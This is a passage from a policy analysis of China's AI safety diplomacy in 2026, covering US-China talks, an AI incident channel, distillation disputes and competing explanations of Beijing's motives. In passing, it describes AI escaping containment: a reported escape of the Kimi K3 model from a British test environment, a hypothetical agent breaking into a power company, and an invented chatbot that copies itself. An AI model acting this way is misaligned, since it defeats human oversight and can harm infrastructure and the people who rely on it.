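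But the chair's statement makes no safety promise that anyone could measure. It contains no deadline, no threshold that a model must not cross and no way of checking whether a company has been prudent. It also doesn't use the phrase "loss of control". A chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting, so the other governments didn't sign it.

Xi was much more precise about aid, making pledges that can be checked in 2031. He said China would give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. It would also develop AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system.

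CAICT, the research academy whose head lectured the Politburo in January, made a more practical offer on safety. At a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July, it started an initiative for organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for testing large models, Tanner and colleagues report. Shared tests would help other countries judge Chinese models as well as American ones, provided CAICT's partners can choose what to test for.

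### Access, the UN and opposition to blocs

When Beijing raises AI safety abroad, it usually also demands access to the technology for poorer countries, a central role for the UN, and an end to technology blocs.

In Shanghai, after his line about human control, Xi called for opposition to both "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. He was presumably thinking of American limits on chip exports. The Fudan report complains that Washington and its allies are forming technology circles that exclude China. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, fits this description. It had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit.

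On access, Xi warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI". Many governments agree with his priorities. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Chinese diplomats who offer training and open models are therefore responding to a demand from other governments.

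American policy has made it easier for Beijing to present itself as the UN's supporter. At the 2026 summit in India, the head of the US delegation said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

There is a reasonable case for linking safety with access. Countries that can't use advanced AI have little to gain from enforcing other people's rules about it, and rules that most of the world ignores won't contain a model that anyone can download. But the link gives Beijing a reason to reject strict controls. Under this policy, a limit on powerful models would count as a bloc or a barrier if it also restricted chip sales or if a small group of rich countries wrote it, however much it reduced the danger.

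### Does this serve Chinese influence?

In Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026), Kendra Schaefer calls the popularity of Chinese open models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to bring other countries onto China's "AI stack", meaning its chips, models and software. She sees WAICO as Beijing's bid to compete with Washington over global rules. She doubts it will succeed, because Chinese-led technology bodies have a patchy record and several recent ones have been abandoned.

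Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that China would put its promises of equality and cultural diversity before its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model with local government data, indigenous languages and traditional characters to depend less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that, despite its calls for respect for other cultures. Still, she thinks China's offer carries weight in most of the world, where countries have no leading AI laboratories of their own.

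Yao answers that poorer countries need the ability to choose, use and govern AI on their own terms, and that China wants to move from exporting technology to building this ability with them. He describes WAICO as a permanent place for countries to coordinate policy and projects. His colleagues at Fudan say the aim is not to create a new form of technological dependence.

An example in the Fudan report shows why critics aren't satisfied. The report praises Malaysia for building "sovereign" AI, and mentions a Malaysian company that runs its systems on Chinese AI chips and DeepSeek's open models. Malaysia can keep its data at home and change the models, which gives it more independence than renting a closed American service would, but it still needs Chinese chips. In discussing rivalry between great powers, the report also warns that small countries which join one ecosystem get locked into its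 standards and data rules. That warning applies to China as much as to the United States.

The members may be harder to tie to one side than either power assumes. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. Accepting offers from both powers is sensible for a country in its position.

The offers still have value, since a flood warning system helps a village just as much if it also wins China friends. The narrower problem for safety is that an organisation that China proposed and hosts, and whose members rely on Chinese technology, is unlikely to be the first to report that a Chinese model is dangerous.

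### A call to slow down, and one from Paris

Western initiatives in the autumn of 2026 gave Beijing several chances to show how concerned it was about frontier AI risk. On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called on AI companies to slow the development of frontier models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American security.

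Guo's first response was hostile. He said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Amodei had combined a warning about AI with one about China, and it isn't clear which Guo meant.

The next day a journalist asked how China assessed AI's risks, and Guo was more conciliatory. He said AI was developing so fast that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) also reports him saying that no single country or company could find effective solutions by itself. His wording closely followed Xi's sentence from July, so the loss-of-control line had become part of the ministry's standard answer.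 Guo does not say in either report whether Chinese companies should slow down.

In November a group led by France made much the same point about cooperation, declaring that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text, which France had published on 9 November as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

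Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Their promises included mechanisms for shutting models down. The French safety group CeSIA said the text was weak because it set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

China didn't sign, and neither did the United States, Google or Meta. Beijing doesn't appear to have given a reason. It may have objected to a small group acting outside the UN, or France may not have asked it to sign. So few signed that China's absence is weak evidence that it is indifferent to the risks. The absence of Chinese companies matters more in practice, because they make the strongest open models, and a promise to build shutdown mechanisms means little for frontier AI as a whole if they haven't joined it.

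### The UN's one-year deadline

At the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to have independent and credible oversight, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported.

He returned to the subject the next day at the UN Security Council, where he called for common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and accountability for the companies that build them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

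According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same debate that he supported the UN as the main channel for governing technology, and he called for a broadly agreed framework and standards. He described "safe and controllable" as a minimum requirement and repeated Xi's words about inherent and derivative risks and about always keeping AI under human control. He also opposed technological barriers, bloc confrontation and the overuse of national security.

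Xinhua's English report, *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), keeps the opposition to blocs and the support for the UN but leaves out the line on human control. Foreign readers of this short version would have learned much more about what China wants from other countries than about the risk it sees.

Fu's position was close to Guterres's on the UN's role and the need for a shared framework, but he doesn't mention the one-year deadline or independent oversight in either Xinhua report. In Shanghai, Xi had asked for a global framework "at an early date", which sets no specific deadline. Independent oversight would be harder for Beijing to accept than the one-year deadline, because outsiders might examine Chinese models and publish their findings. Chinese regulators don't make companies publish their safety tests, and WAICO lists sovereignty near the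 top of its principles.

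## What have China and the United States agreed about AI risk?

By early December 2026, the Chinese and American governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to the US Treasury secretary, Xi and President Donald Trump had also agreed that humans must be involved in major military operations that use AI. None of these agreements limits what a company in either country may build or release.

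### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials from the two governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They produced no joint statement, project or set of rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American pressure on their AI industry, including the controls on advanced chips. Both sides said they wanted to keep talking.

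The two governments seem to have come to the talks for different reasons. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led its delegation, supported by the agencies that regulate AI. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had once used climate talks. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the meeting as a discussion of dangerous technology.

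The channel lapsed after Trump returned to office in 2025. Asia Society mainly blames the fact that generalist diplomats and White House officials ran it, without institutions that could test advanced models or decide what to do about them. That is probably only part of the explanation, since a new president could just as easily drop a channel run by engineers. Geopolitechs describes the new administration as lukewarm about safety talks and much more interested in chips.

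After the Geneva talks, Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024. The White House said they had agreed that people must stay in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society still considered this the two countries' only concrete understanding about AI.

The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so an AI system could still interpret radar data or rank the options for the person who decides. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He suggests going through nuclear systems and conflict scenarios step by step to find the specific risks, and persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle (Xiao, Sun and colleagues 2026, in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*). He also admits that verification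 is a problem. The two presidents promised only not to hand a decision over to a machine, which does little about a machine that acts without permission.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen, 2026

On 19 May 2026, a few days after Trump visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Washington issued no matching statement at the time, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* pointed out.

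Trump was ambivalent. When a Fox News interviewer asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails to stop AI from going crazy, much of his answer was about power plants and America's lead. He said he wanted some guardrails, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing". Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was more definite, and his stated worry was misuse. He told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminals.

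The two countries have held the dialogue at least once, when Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, during a round of trade talks. At a briefing, China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). State television's account of the briefing says He and Bessent are the leads for their respective sides.

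In New York, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). Beijing did not say at first whether it would accept, but it did within a week. On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with "the next round" due in November.

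*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials don't seem to have adopted the term. In Xinhua's Chinese readout of the presidents' next meeting, Xi uses the ordinary word for AI, and "superintelligence" (*chaoji zhineng*, 超级智能) appears only in the summary of what Trump said.

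That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It isn't clear whether officials also held a separate November round or have exchanged any testing methods.

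In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's "security risks" and keep AI always under human control, according to Xinhua's English report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese word for "security" is again *anquan*, which also covers safety. In September, according to Xinhua's Chinese readout of the White House talks, he had proposed working together to prevent the abuse of AI and keep it under human control. By November he had taken the line from his July speech in Shanghai directly to the American president, though only in one sentence, after drugs, illegal migrants and telephone fraud.

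The next day, Bessent announced a bigger result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, also quotes a weaker version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The weaker version might not cover a drone choosing a target, which the first version would.

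Xinhua's Chinese readout does not mention military AI, but readouts leave a lot out. Xi could easily have agreed to the principle, which is close to things he says in public. However, Bessent's account seems to be the only evidence so far that he did, and Bessent gave two versions of the commitment in one interview.

| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | Who announced it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
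| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | The White House | How to verify it; which supporting uses of AI are acceptable |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A government dialogue on AI | China | At the time, the agenda and the date |
| Washington, September 2026 | Further rounds of the dialogue; a channel for AI incidents | Both governments | What counts as an incident and who handles it |
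| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent | Whether Beijing accepts this wording |

### When would one side warn the other?

The incident channel is the most practical of these agreements. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security centre, had called for better communication about major AI incidents. She argues that as AI systems become more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may struggle to tell a technical fault from a deliberate attack.

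If an AI agent in a California laboratory escaped its test network and broke into a Chinese power company's computers, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States into critical infrastructure. A quick message from Washington might keep them from retaliating, if they believed it.

If one government warned the other that it had lost control of a program, the other might not believe it, because the two governments do hack each other. After the May summit, Trump said he had raised Chinese cyberattacks with Xi, who brought up American ones. "What they do, we do too," Trump told reporters. A government caught spying could use a loss of control as an excuse, so the warning would need technical details that the other side could check, which security agencies usually dislike sharing.

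Bessent has said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify who would staff the channel for these warnings or what should happen after an alert.

Warnings about one's "own models" make sense for American companies that host their models and can watch what they do. They work badly for China's open-weight models, which people around the world run on their own computers. British testers, for example, were running the Chinese model Kimi K3 when it got out of their test environment in August. Beijing may not hear about an incident involving a model that someone else is running, and then it can't warn Washington.

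The channel is worth having even though it is imperfect. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the Associated Press that it set a precedent other countries might follow. The channel also requires little of either government, which is probably why they agreed on it within a week.

### Who would do the work?

Exchanging methods for testing models is harder, because each country would need an institution that can test them and has the authority to share what it learns. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who understand advanced models are often not the people with power.

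On the American side, CAISI has the most experience testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their systems, but it can't stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. That experience makes it useful on the subject, but it does the testing in a top-secret setting, so it is an unlikely partner for Chinese scientists.

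China has a similar problem. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has the skills but no clear power over companies, while the Cyberspace Administration, which does have that power, mostly judges content. If CAISI's staff wanted to compare methods with a Chinese counterpart, it isn't obvious which institution they should contact.

Instead, trade negotiators are in charge. This has an advantage over the Geneva arrangement, because He and Bessent deal directly with their presidents and meet often. But the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to be stretched. AI has also become one item in a negotiation about tariffs. If the tariff truce collapsed, the AI talks could easily stop too, even though both countries would have the same interest in avoiding an AI accident as before.

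Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce a mix of expert exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. That looks about right, and it would be slow compared with AI development, where Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three months after Kimi K3.

### Chips and copied models

The two governments have made progress on AI safety partly by leaving chips out of their talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said they did not discuss chip controls in Beijing in May. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the subject did not come up in the AI talks in New York either.

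The dispute continued anyway. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) listed AI chips and export controls among the big remaining disagreements. Analysts said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) that the new restrictions could test the détente.

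Chips and safety are hard to separate for long because the American government regards its lead in AI as a safety measure. Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Xi told Trump in September that both countries should play to their strengths and not put up defences against each other. This is about as close as the readout comes to setting a condition for cooperation on AI, and for Beijing the chip controls are the most obvious defence to remove. Xiao similarly asks Washington for a "shift in mindset", away from treating China only as a rival.

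The other dispute is over copying through *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but using a competitor's model without permission is more contentious. By May, three major American developers had reported "distillation attacks", according to CSIS.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors, but distillation is not illegal in itself. In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

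Distillation is a standard technique, as the Chinese officials said, but that doesn't resolve a complaint about using another company's product in violation of its terms of service. People also disagree about how much Chinese companies gain from it. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

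The dispute makes safety cooperation harder. A useful exchange about testing would cover how a model behaves, where its safeguards fail and how testers learned this. An American company that thinks Moonshot is copying its model will not want the US government to share that information with the Chinese government. Asia Society also lists distillation as one reason the two sides find AI-enabled hacking so hard to discuss.

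### What the unofficial talks found

Scholars and former officials began discussing these matters before the governments did. Since October 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security. They have also published reports on terminology, including what "loss of control" means.

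According to Xiao and colleagues, unofficial talks in recent years have covered subjects including loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and ways of building confidence. Xiao writes that many experts on both sides have similar concerns, whatever their political differences. Sun lists loss of control over advanced systems first among the technical risks that both countries face. He hopes thinking about such risks could turn "technological competitors" into "co-risk bearers".

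But Xiao is concerned mainly with people using AI to do harm, particularly through cyberattacks and biological misuse, rather than with loss of control. Sun lists loss of control alongside chatbots' false answers, without saying that it is more serious. The Tsinghua scholars clearly accept loss of control as a proper subject for talks between the two countries, though it is less clear how much weight they give it.

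Three Americans went to China in April 2026 to discuss loss of control over AI. Steven Kelly had worked on cybersecurity at the White House and Mark Beall on AI policy at the Pentagon. Karson Elmgren studies Chinese AI policy. They spoke at forums in Shanghai and Beijing and met privately with researchers, officials and company representatives. Kelly presented a method borrowed from intelligence work, in which analysts agree in advance on signs that a crisis is coming and then watch for them. The method is similar to the "early warning" that Xi has repeatedly called for.

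Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) concluded in *Ahead of Beijing* that there was a basis for structured dialogue. However, they had gone to China to make the case for cooperation, and they say much more about their own arguments than about what their Chinese counterparts told them. Their conclusion is therefore modest evidence that some well-connected people in China will discuss the subject seriously. The same caution applies to the Tsinghua talks, since people who attend 14 rounds of discussions on AI risk are probably more worried about it than colleagues who don't.

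The unofficial talks may still have helped. The governments now plan to exchange testing methods and have agreed to an incident channel, and Xiao had proposed something close to both. Sun had suggested extending the nuclear principle to other weapons, which resembles the commitment Bessent described in November. But these ideas are fairly obvious, so officials may have arrived at them without help from scholars.

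### Would China slow down?

The agreements all concern talking, warning and keeping humans involved. None covers how fast either country develops AI, the subject of a September appeal by Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Sedensky reported that Trump rejected such appeals, arguing that slowing down would help China catch up.

His objection assumes that Chinese companies would carry on at full speed. Guo's two replies in September neither confirmed nor denied this.

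Much evidence supports Trump's assumption. The same weekend as the American appeal, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for resources to be mobilised nationwide to reduce China's dependence on foreign AI technology. Premier Li Qiang's instructions in February were mostly about innovation and the supply of computing power. No Chinese rule limits how powerful a model a company may train. The country that is behind also gains the most if the country ahead pauses.

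Other evidence shows that Beijing will accept delay when it has a reason. Regulators held up approvals for self-driving cars after a fatal crash, and chatbots can't launch without clearance. Z.AI published the weights of one model only after finishing its safety evaluations. But these delays apply to product releases, while the American appeal was about developing more powerful models.

The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. According to CSIS, none had reportedly arrived by May because the Party had restricted purchases. In November Bessent still saw few Chinese orders, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips. A government that wanted the most powerful AI as soon as possible would presumably have bought all the H200s it could get. Beijing has put independence ahead of speed here, so speed isn't its overriding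 goal, but this doesn't show whether it would slow down for safety.

Two American complaints are also in some tension. If Chinese companies advance mainly by distilling American models, as the official quoted by Reuters suggested, a pause in the United States would leave them with nothing new to copy. They could catch up with the best American models but might find it much harder to surpass them. If distillation is only one of several factors, they would have less trouble doing so, and Trump's objection is stronger.

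China would probably not slow down alone, and the United States shows no sign of doing so either. Nobody knows whether Beijing would join a mutual slowdown, because Washington doesn't appear to have proposed one. Each side would want to check that the other was complying, perhaps by inspecting data centres or large training runs. But China's regulators don't even make companies publish their safety tests, and the United States keeps its main new test of hacking ability secret. An early agreement therefore looks unlikely, even if both presidents came to want one. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

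## How do analysts explain the warning?

Few analysts have written about the January warning. Most of what they say about Xi's motives concerns his April 2025 remarks to the Politburo or his July 2026 speech in Shanghai. The Shanghai speech may make him look more worried than he was in January. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a shift in his tone from AI "might go wrong" to AI "is going wrong", after he told China's scientists on 8 July that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword".

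Analysts offer four main explanations, and many of them combine two or more. Each implies something about how Beijing would behave.

| Explanation | What Beijing would do if it were true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders fear catastrophic AI | Require tests for dangerous capabilities, including before release, and hold back models that fail | Further warnings and incidents, but still no such rule |
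| Leaders fear for Party rule and social order | Enforce mainly against content, and intervene over jobs, fraud and children | Costly limits on a model that is politically harmless |
| Leaders want to discipline officials and companies while spreading AI | Stop duplicate projects, punish waste and keep promoting adoption | No change in how the Party judges local officials |
| Leaders want standing abroad | Talk about safety more to foreigners than at home, and make cheap promises | Warnings in closed domestic meetings, or consent to outside inspection |

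### Fear of catastrophic AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, takes Chinese leaders' statements largely at face value. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects them as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate on AI. The most striking official statement is from 2023, when China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

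Zhang's words show that Chinese diplomats were talking about loss of control well before 2026. But MIRI mixes officials' statements with those of scientists such as Zeng Yi, who speaks about human extinction in terms that no Chinese leader uses. Several of the official quotations call only for international cooperation. MIRI also wants a halt that would require China's cooperation, so it has a reason to read the quotations generously.

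In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo calls Xi's July remarks on safety "groundbreaking". He writes that Chinese discussions of AI *anquan* had usually been about public safety and social stability but were beginning to cover loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. Writing in DigiChina in 2025, Scott Singer noted that Xi had called AI a "global public good", a phrase that Chinese and foreign scientists had used in a statement on AI safety issued in Venice in 2024. He took this as a sign that ideas from the international safety debate could enter Chinese policy.

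Beijing's behaviour only partly supports this explanation. The Reuters report in The Straits Times concludes that the authorities consider an escape from human oversight "serious enough to plan for". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and raises the question of whether this could exceed human control. However, China still lacks the binding tests that a frightened government would presumably want. It also hasn't made a proposal like Anthropic's to place independent monitors inside AI companies.

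The missing rules don't settle whether fear of catastrophe is driving policy, because governments often worry about a danger for years before they legislate, and Chinese officials are drafting an AI law. If that law omits tests for dangerous capabilities, fear of catastrophe will be a much less believable explanation.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group attributes the timing to China's progress in AI. She writes in DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged behind American ones, and began to talk about it more as the gap closed. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, also links the risk to how advanced the models are. Thorbecke reports that he wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that Americans were debating, and said its developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel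 it too. Xu also acknowledged the need for balance, but leaders who share his view would have little reason to slow AI development yet.

### Fear for Party rule and social order

Meaghan Tobin and Xinyun Wu write directly about the January warning in a New York Times story, which The Star reprinted. They write that China's leaders are counting on AI for economic growth but can't let it disrupt Chinese society or weaken the Party's hold. They compare AI with the internet, which looked like a threat to the Party's survival until Beijing censored it and tightly controlled the big internet companies.

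Contacts close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin in Shanghai that "safety" in practice meant security and information control. He therefore expects foreign proposals about loss of control to fail in Beijing, but thinks proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI might succeed.

Beyond the concern about censorship, Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the government's plan to spread AI could cause unrest by succeeding. His example is the *gaokao*, the university entrance exam that gives young people from any background a route upward. In 2025 Chinese technology companies had to switch off some AI functions nationwide for the four days of the exam to prevent cheating. But a shutdown can't help a student who chooses a subject at 18 and finds at 22 that AI has transformed the field. Singer thinks unemployed graduates with prestigious science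 degrees would be a new threat to stability.

In this scenario, society gets out of control even though every machine does what its owner wants. Chinese economists share some of this worry. Cai Fang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, for example, says technological progress has no "trickle down effect" on employment.

Much of what Chinese regulators do fits this explanation, including the content tests, the campaign against AI misuse and the rules on companion chatbots. The minister of state security's September article, which put political security first, fits it too. In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) noted that Beijing warned of threats to political, economic and social stability while dismissing the American appeals.

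The explanation accounts less well for official interest in AI that copies itself and seeks power, because a censor doesn't need to know whether a model can do either. Sheehan and Singer point out that a runaway system would also escape the Party's control. That gives leaders a reason to fear losing both political control and control of AI, but it makes the two fears almost impossible to distinguish in their speeches. An order to delay a profitable model that was politically harmless but hard to control would be much better evidence that they fear runaway AI itself, but no such order is publicly known.

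### A message to officials and companies

Two months before the January seminar, Daniel Fu's *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (2025) described a leadership that was increasingly listening to AI sceptics. The main complaint it reports is that provinces are copying one another. Guangxi's Party secretary had said the province "cannot be absent" from AI, although it has little role in the national industry. The scientist Tan Tieniu, who lectured China's legislators on AI in 2018, warned that duplicate projects would leave overcapacity and bad debts. Even the chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, Sun Weimin, thought people were exaggerating what large models could do for production.

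At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi said officials always proposed the same few things, naming AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. He asked whether every province should be developing them.

Fu wasn't writing about the January speech, but his account suits its audience of provincial and ministerial leaders well. They would have heard an instruction to adopt AI where it was useful and leave the direction to the centre. Graham Webster of Stanford similarly told The New York Times that regulators expect AI to transform society and therefore want the state to guide the change. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees the same attitude in Xi's July speech. She thinks he wants AI to serve development and stability, and doesn't want policymakers to become so absorbed in AI that they forget this.

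Fu's evidence explains why Xi told the seminar not to rush into new industries. It doesn't explain his sentence about loss of control, because Xi treats reckless investment and technology running out of control as separate problems.

Local officials also have incentives that conflict with the warning. According to Graylin and colleagues, the Party judges regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. An official can do better on at least three of those measures by opening an AI park. If Beijing seriously wanted more caution, it would probably have to add AI safety to the list or punish someone prominent for ignoring safety. Fu doubted that tighter oversight would work evenly across the provinces, and thought Xi might push ahead anyway because of the rivalry with Washington.

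### Standing abroad

Lu also suspects a diplomatic motive. More than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state signed a call in 2025 for the UN to set binding "red lines" for AI. She argues in DigiChina that as Chinese models catch up, Beijing has more reason to show people like these that it shares their concerns, particularly in countries where Chinese companies hope to sell AI. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". Johanna Costigan thinks the warning is aimed mostly at poorer countries, and that Beijing no longer feels it needs to be subtle about recruiting them.

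This suspicion predates the warning. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained linked to geopolitical competition.

The diplomatic motive is a convincing explanation of the Shanghai speech but a poor one of the January warning. In Shanghai, Xi was addressing foreign leaders, and his promises about safety required very little of China. The January warning appeared in the middle of a long Chinese-language feature about a domestic Party meeting, which is an odd place for a message to foreigners. The Foreign Ministry later left loss of control out of its summary of the Shanghai speech, and Xinhua left the ambassador's line on human control out of its English report of the November Security Council debate. Officials who mainly wanted credit abroad for worrying about AI would have kept both.

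Inspection would be a stricter test. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for AI safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. These were private opinions. If the government let outsiders examine Chinese models and publish what they found, it would be making a real concession, and few people could call its safety talk mere diplomacy.

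### When safety and growth conflict

The four motives can coexist. A compulsory check before release lets officials look for forbidden content and dangerous capabilities, gives central authorities power over companies, and makes China look responsible to other governments. The people who approve a leader's speech can also favour the same sentence for different reasons. A security official may be concerned about rumours and hackers, and a diplomat about votes at the UN.

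The explanations lead to different predictions when safety requires large sacrifices. Suppose Lantern, the invented chatbot from Hangzhou, has passed its content tests. Hospitals and factories are waiting for it, and several foreign governments want to download the weights. Then a laboratory finds that Lantern sometimes copies itself to other computers during long tasks, and fixing this will take a year.

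Leaders who feared catastrophe would stop the release despite the lost growth, and would want to know what the company was training next. Leaders who feared mainly for Party rule might allow a version that runs only on the company's servers, where censors could watch it and switch it off. Leaders who wanted discipline would ask whether the company had broken an instruction and, if it hadn't, would probably let approved customers use the model. If leaders cared most about reputation, their response would depend largely on who had found the fault. They would need to delay the release publicly if foreign testers had found it, but could keep a discovery inside China secret.

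The closest public case to this is Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment in August 2026. No public penalty followed, which counts slightly against the idea that fear of catastrophe drives leaders. But Kimi K3 was an open-weight model, so by then an order to withdraw it would have achieved little.

### How much can a leader's words prove?

Analysts who study Party texts usually look for changes, because so much of the language repeats. Repetition is hard to interpret because it could mean that the leadership's thinking hasn't changed, or only that drafters reused approved phrases to be safe. A new word, such as "unprecedented" in Xi's 2025 remarks on AI risk, is better evidence of the leadership's thinking, but it may have little practical effect. In DigiChina, Wagner and Zhou doubted that Xi's call for faster rules would speed up the standards bodies, which already had detailed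 work plans.

Many people also work on Xi's speeches. His use of terms from TC260 or from a statement by scientists shows that someone involved in the drafting knew those terms, but not that Xi shares the beliefs of the people who coined them. Lu's observation that safety had moved up the text is somewhat stronger evidence, because drafters think carefully about order, but they could have moved it up for any of the four reasons.

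Omissions from official texts are the weakest evidence of what Beijing thinks. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* records the Chinese scholar Gong Ke pointing out that the AI Plus plan of August 2025, which sets out how to spread AI through the economy, doesn't mention AGI. It doesn't mention chips either, and nobody thinks Beijing is indifferent to chips. Gong concludes that the plan was meant to emphasise adoption, which is about as much as the omission can support. The same caution applies to the January readouts that left out loss of control.

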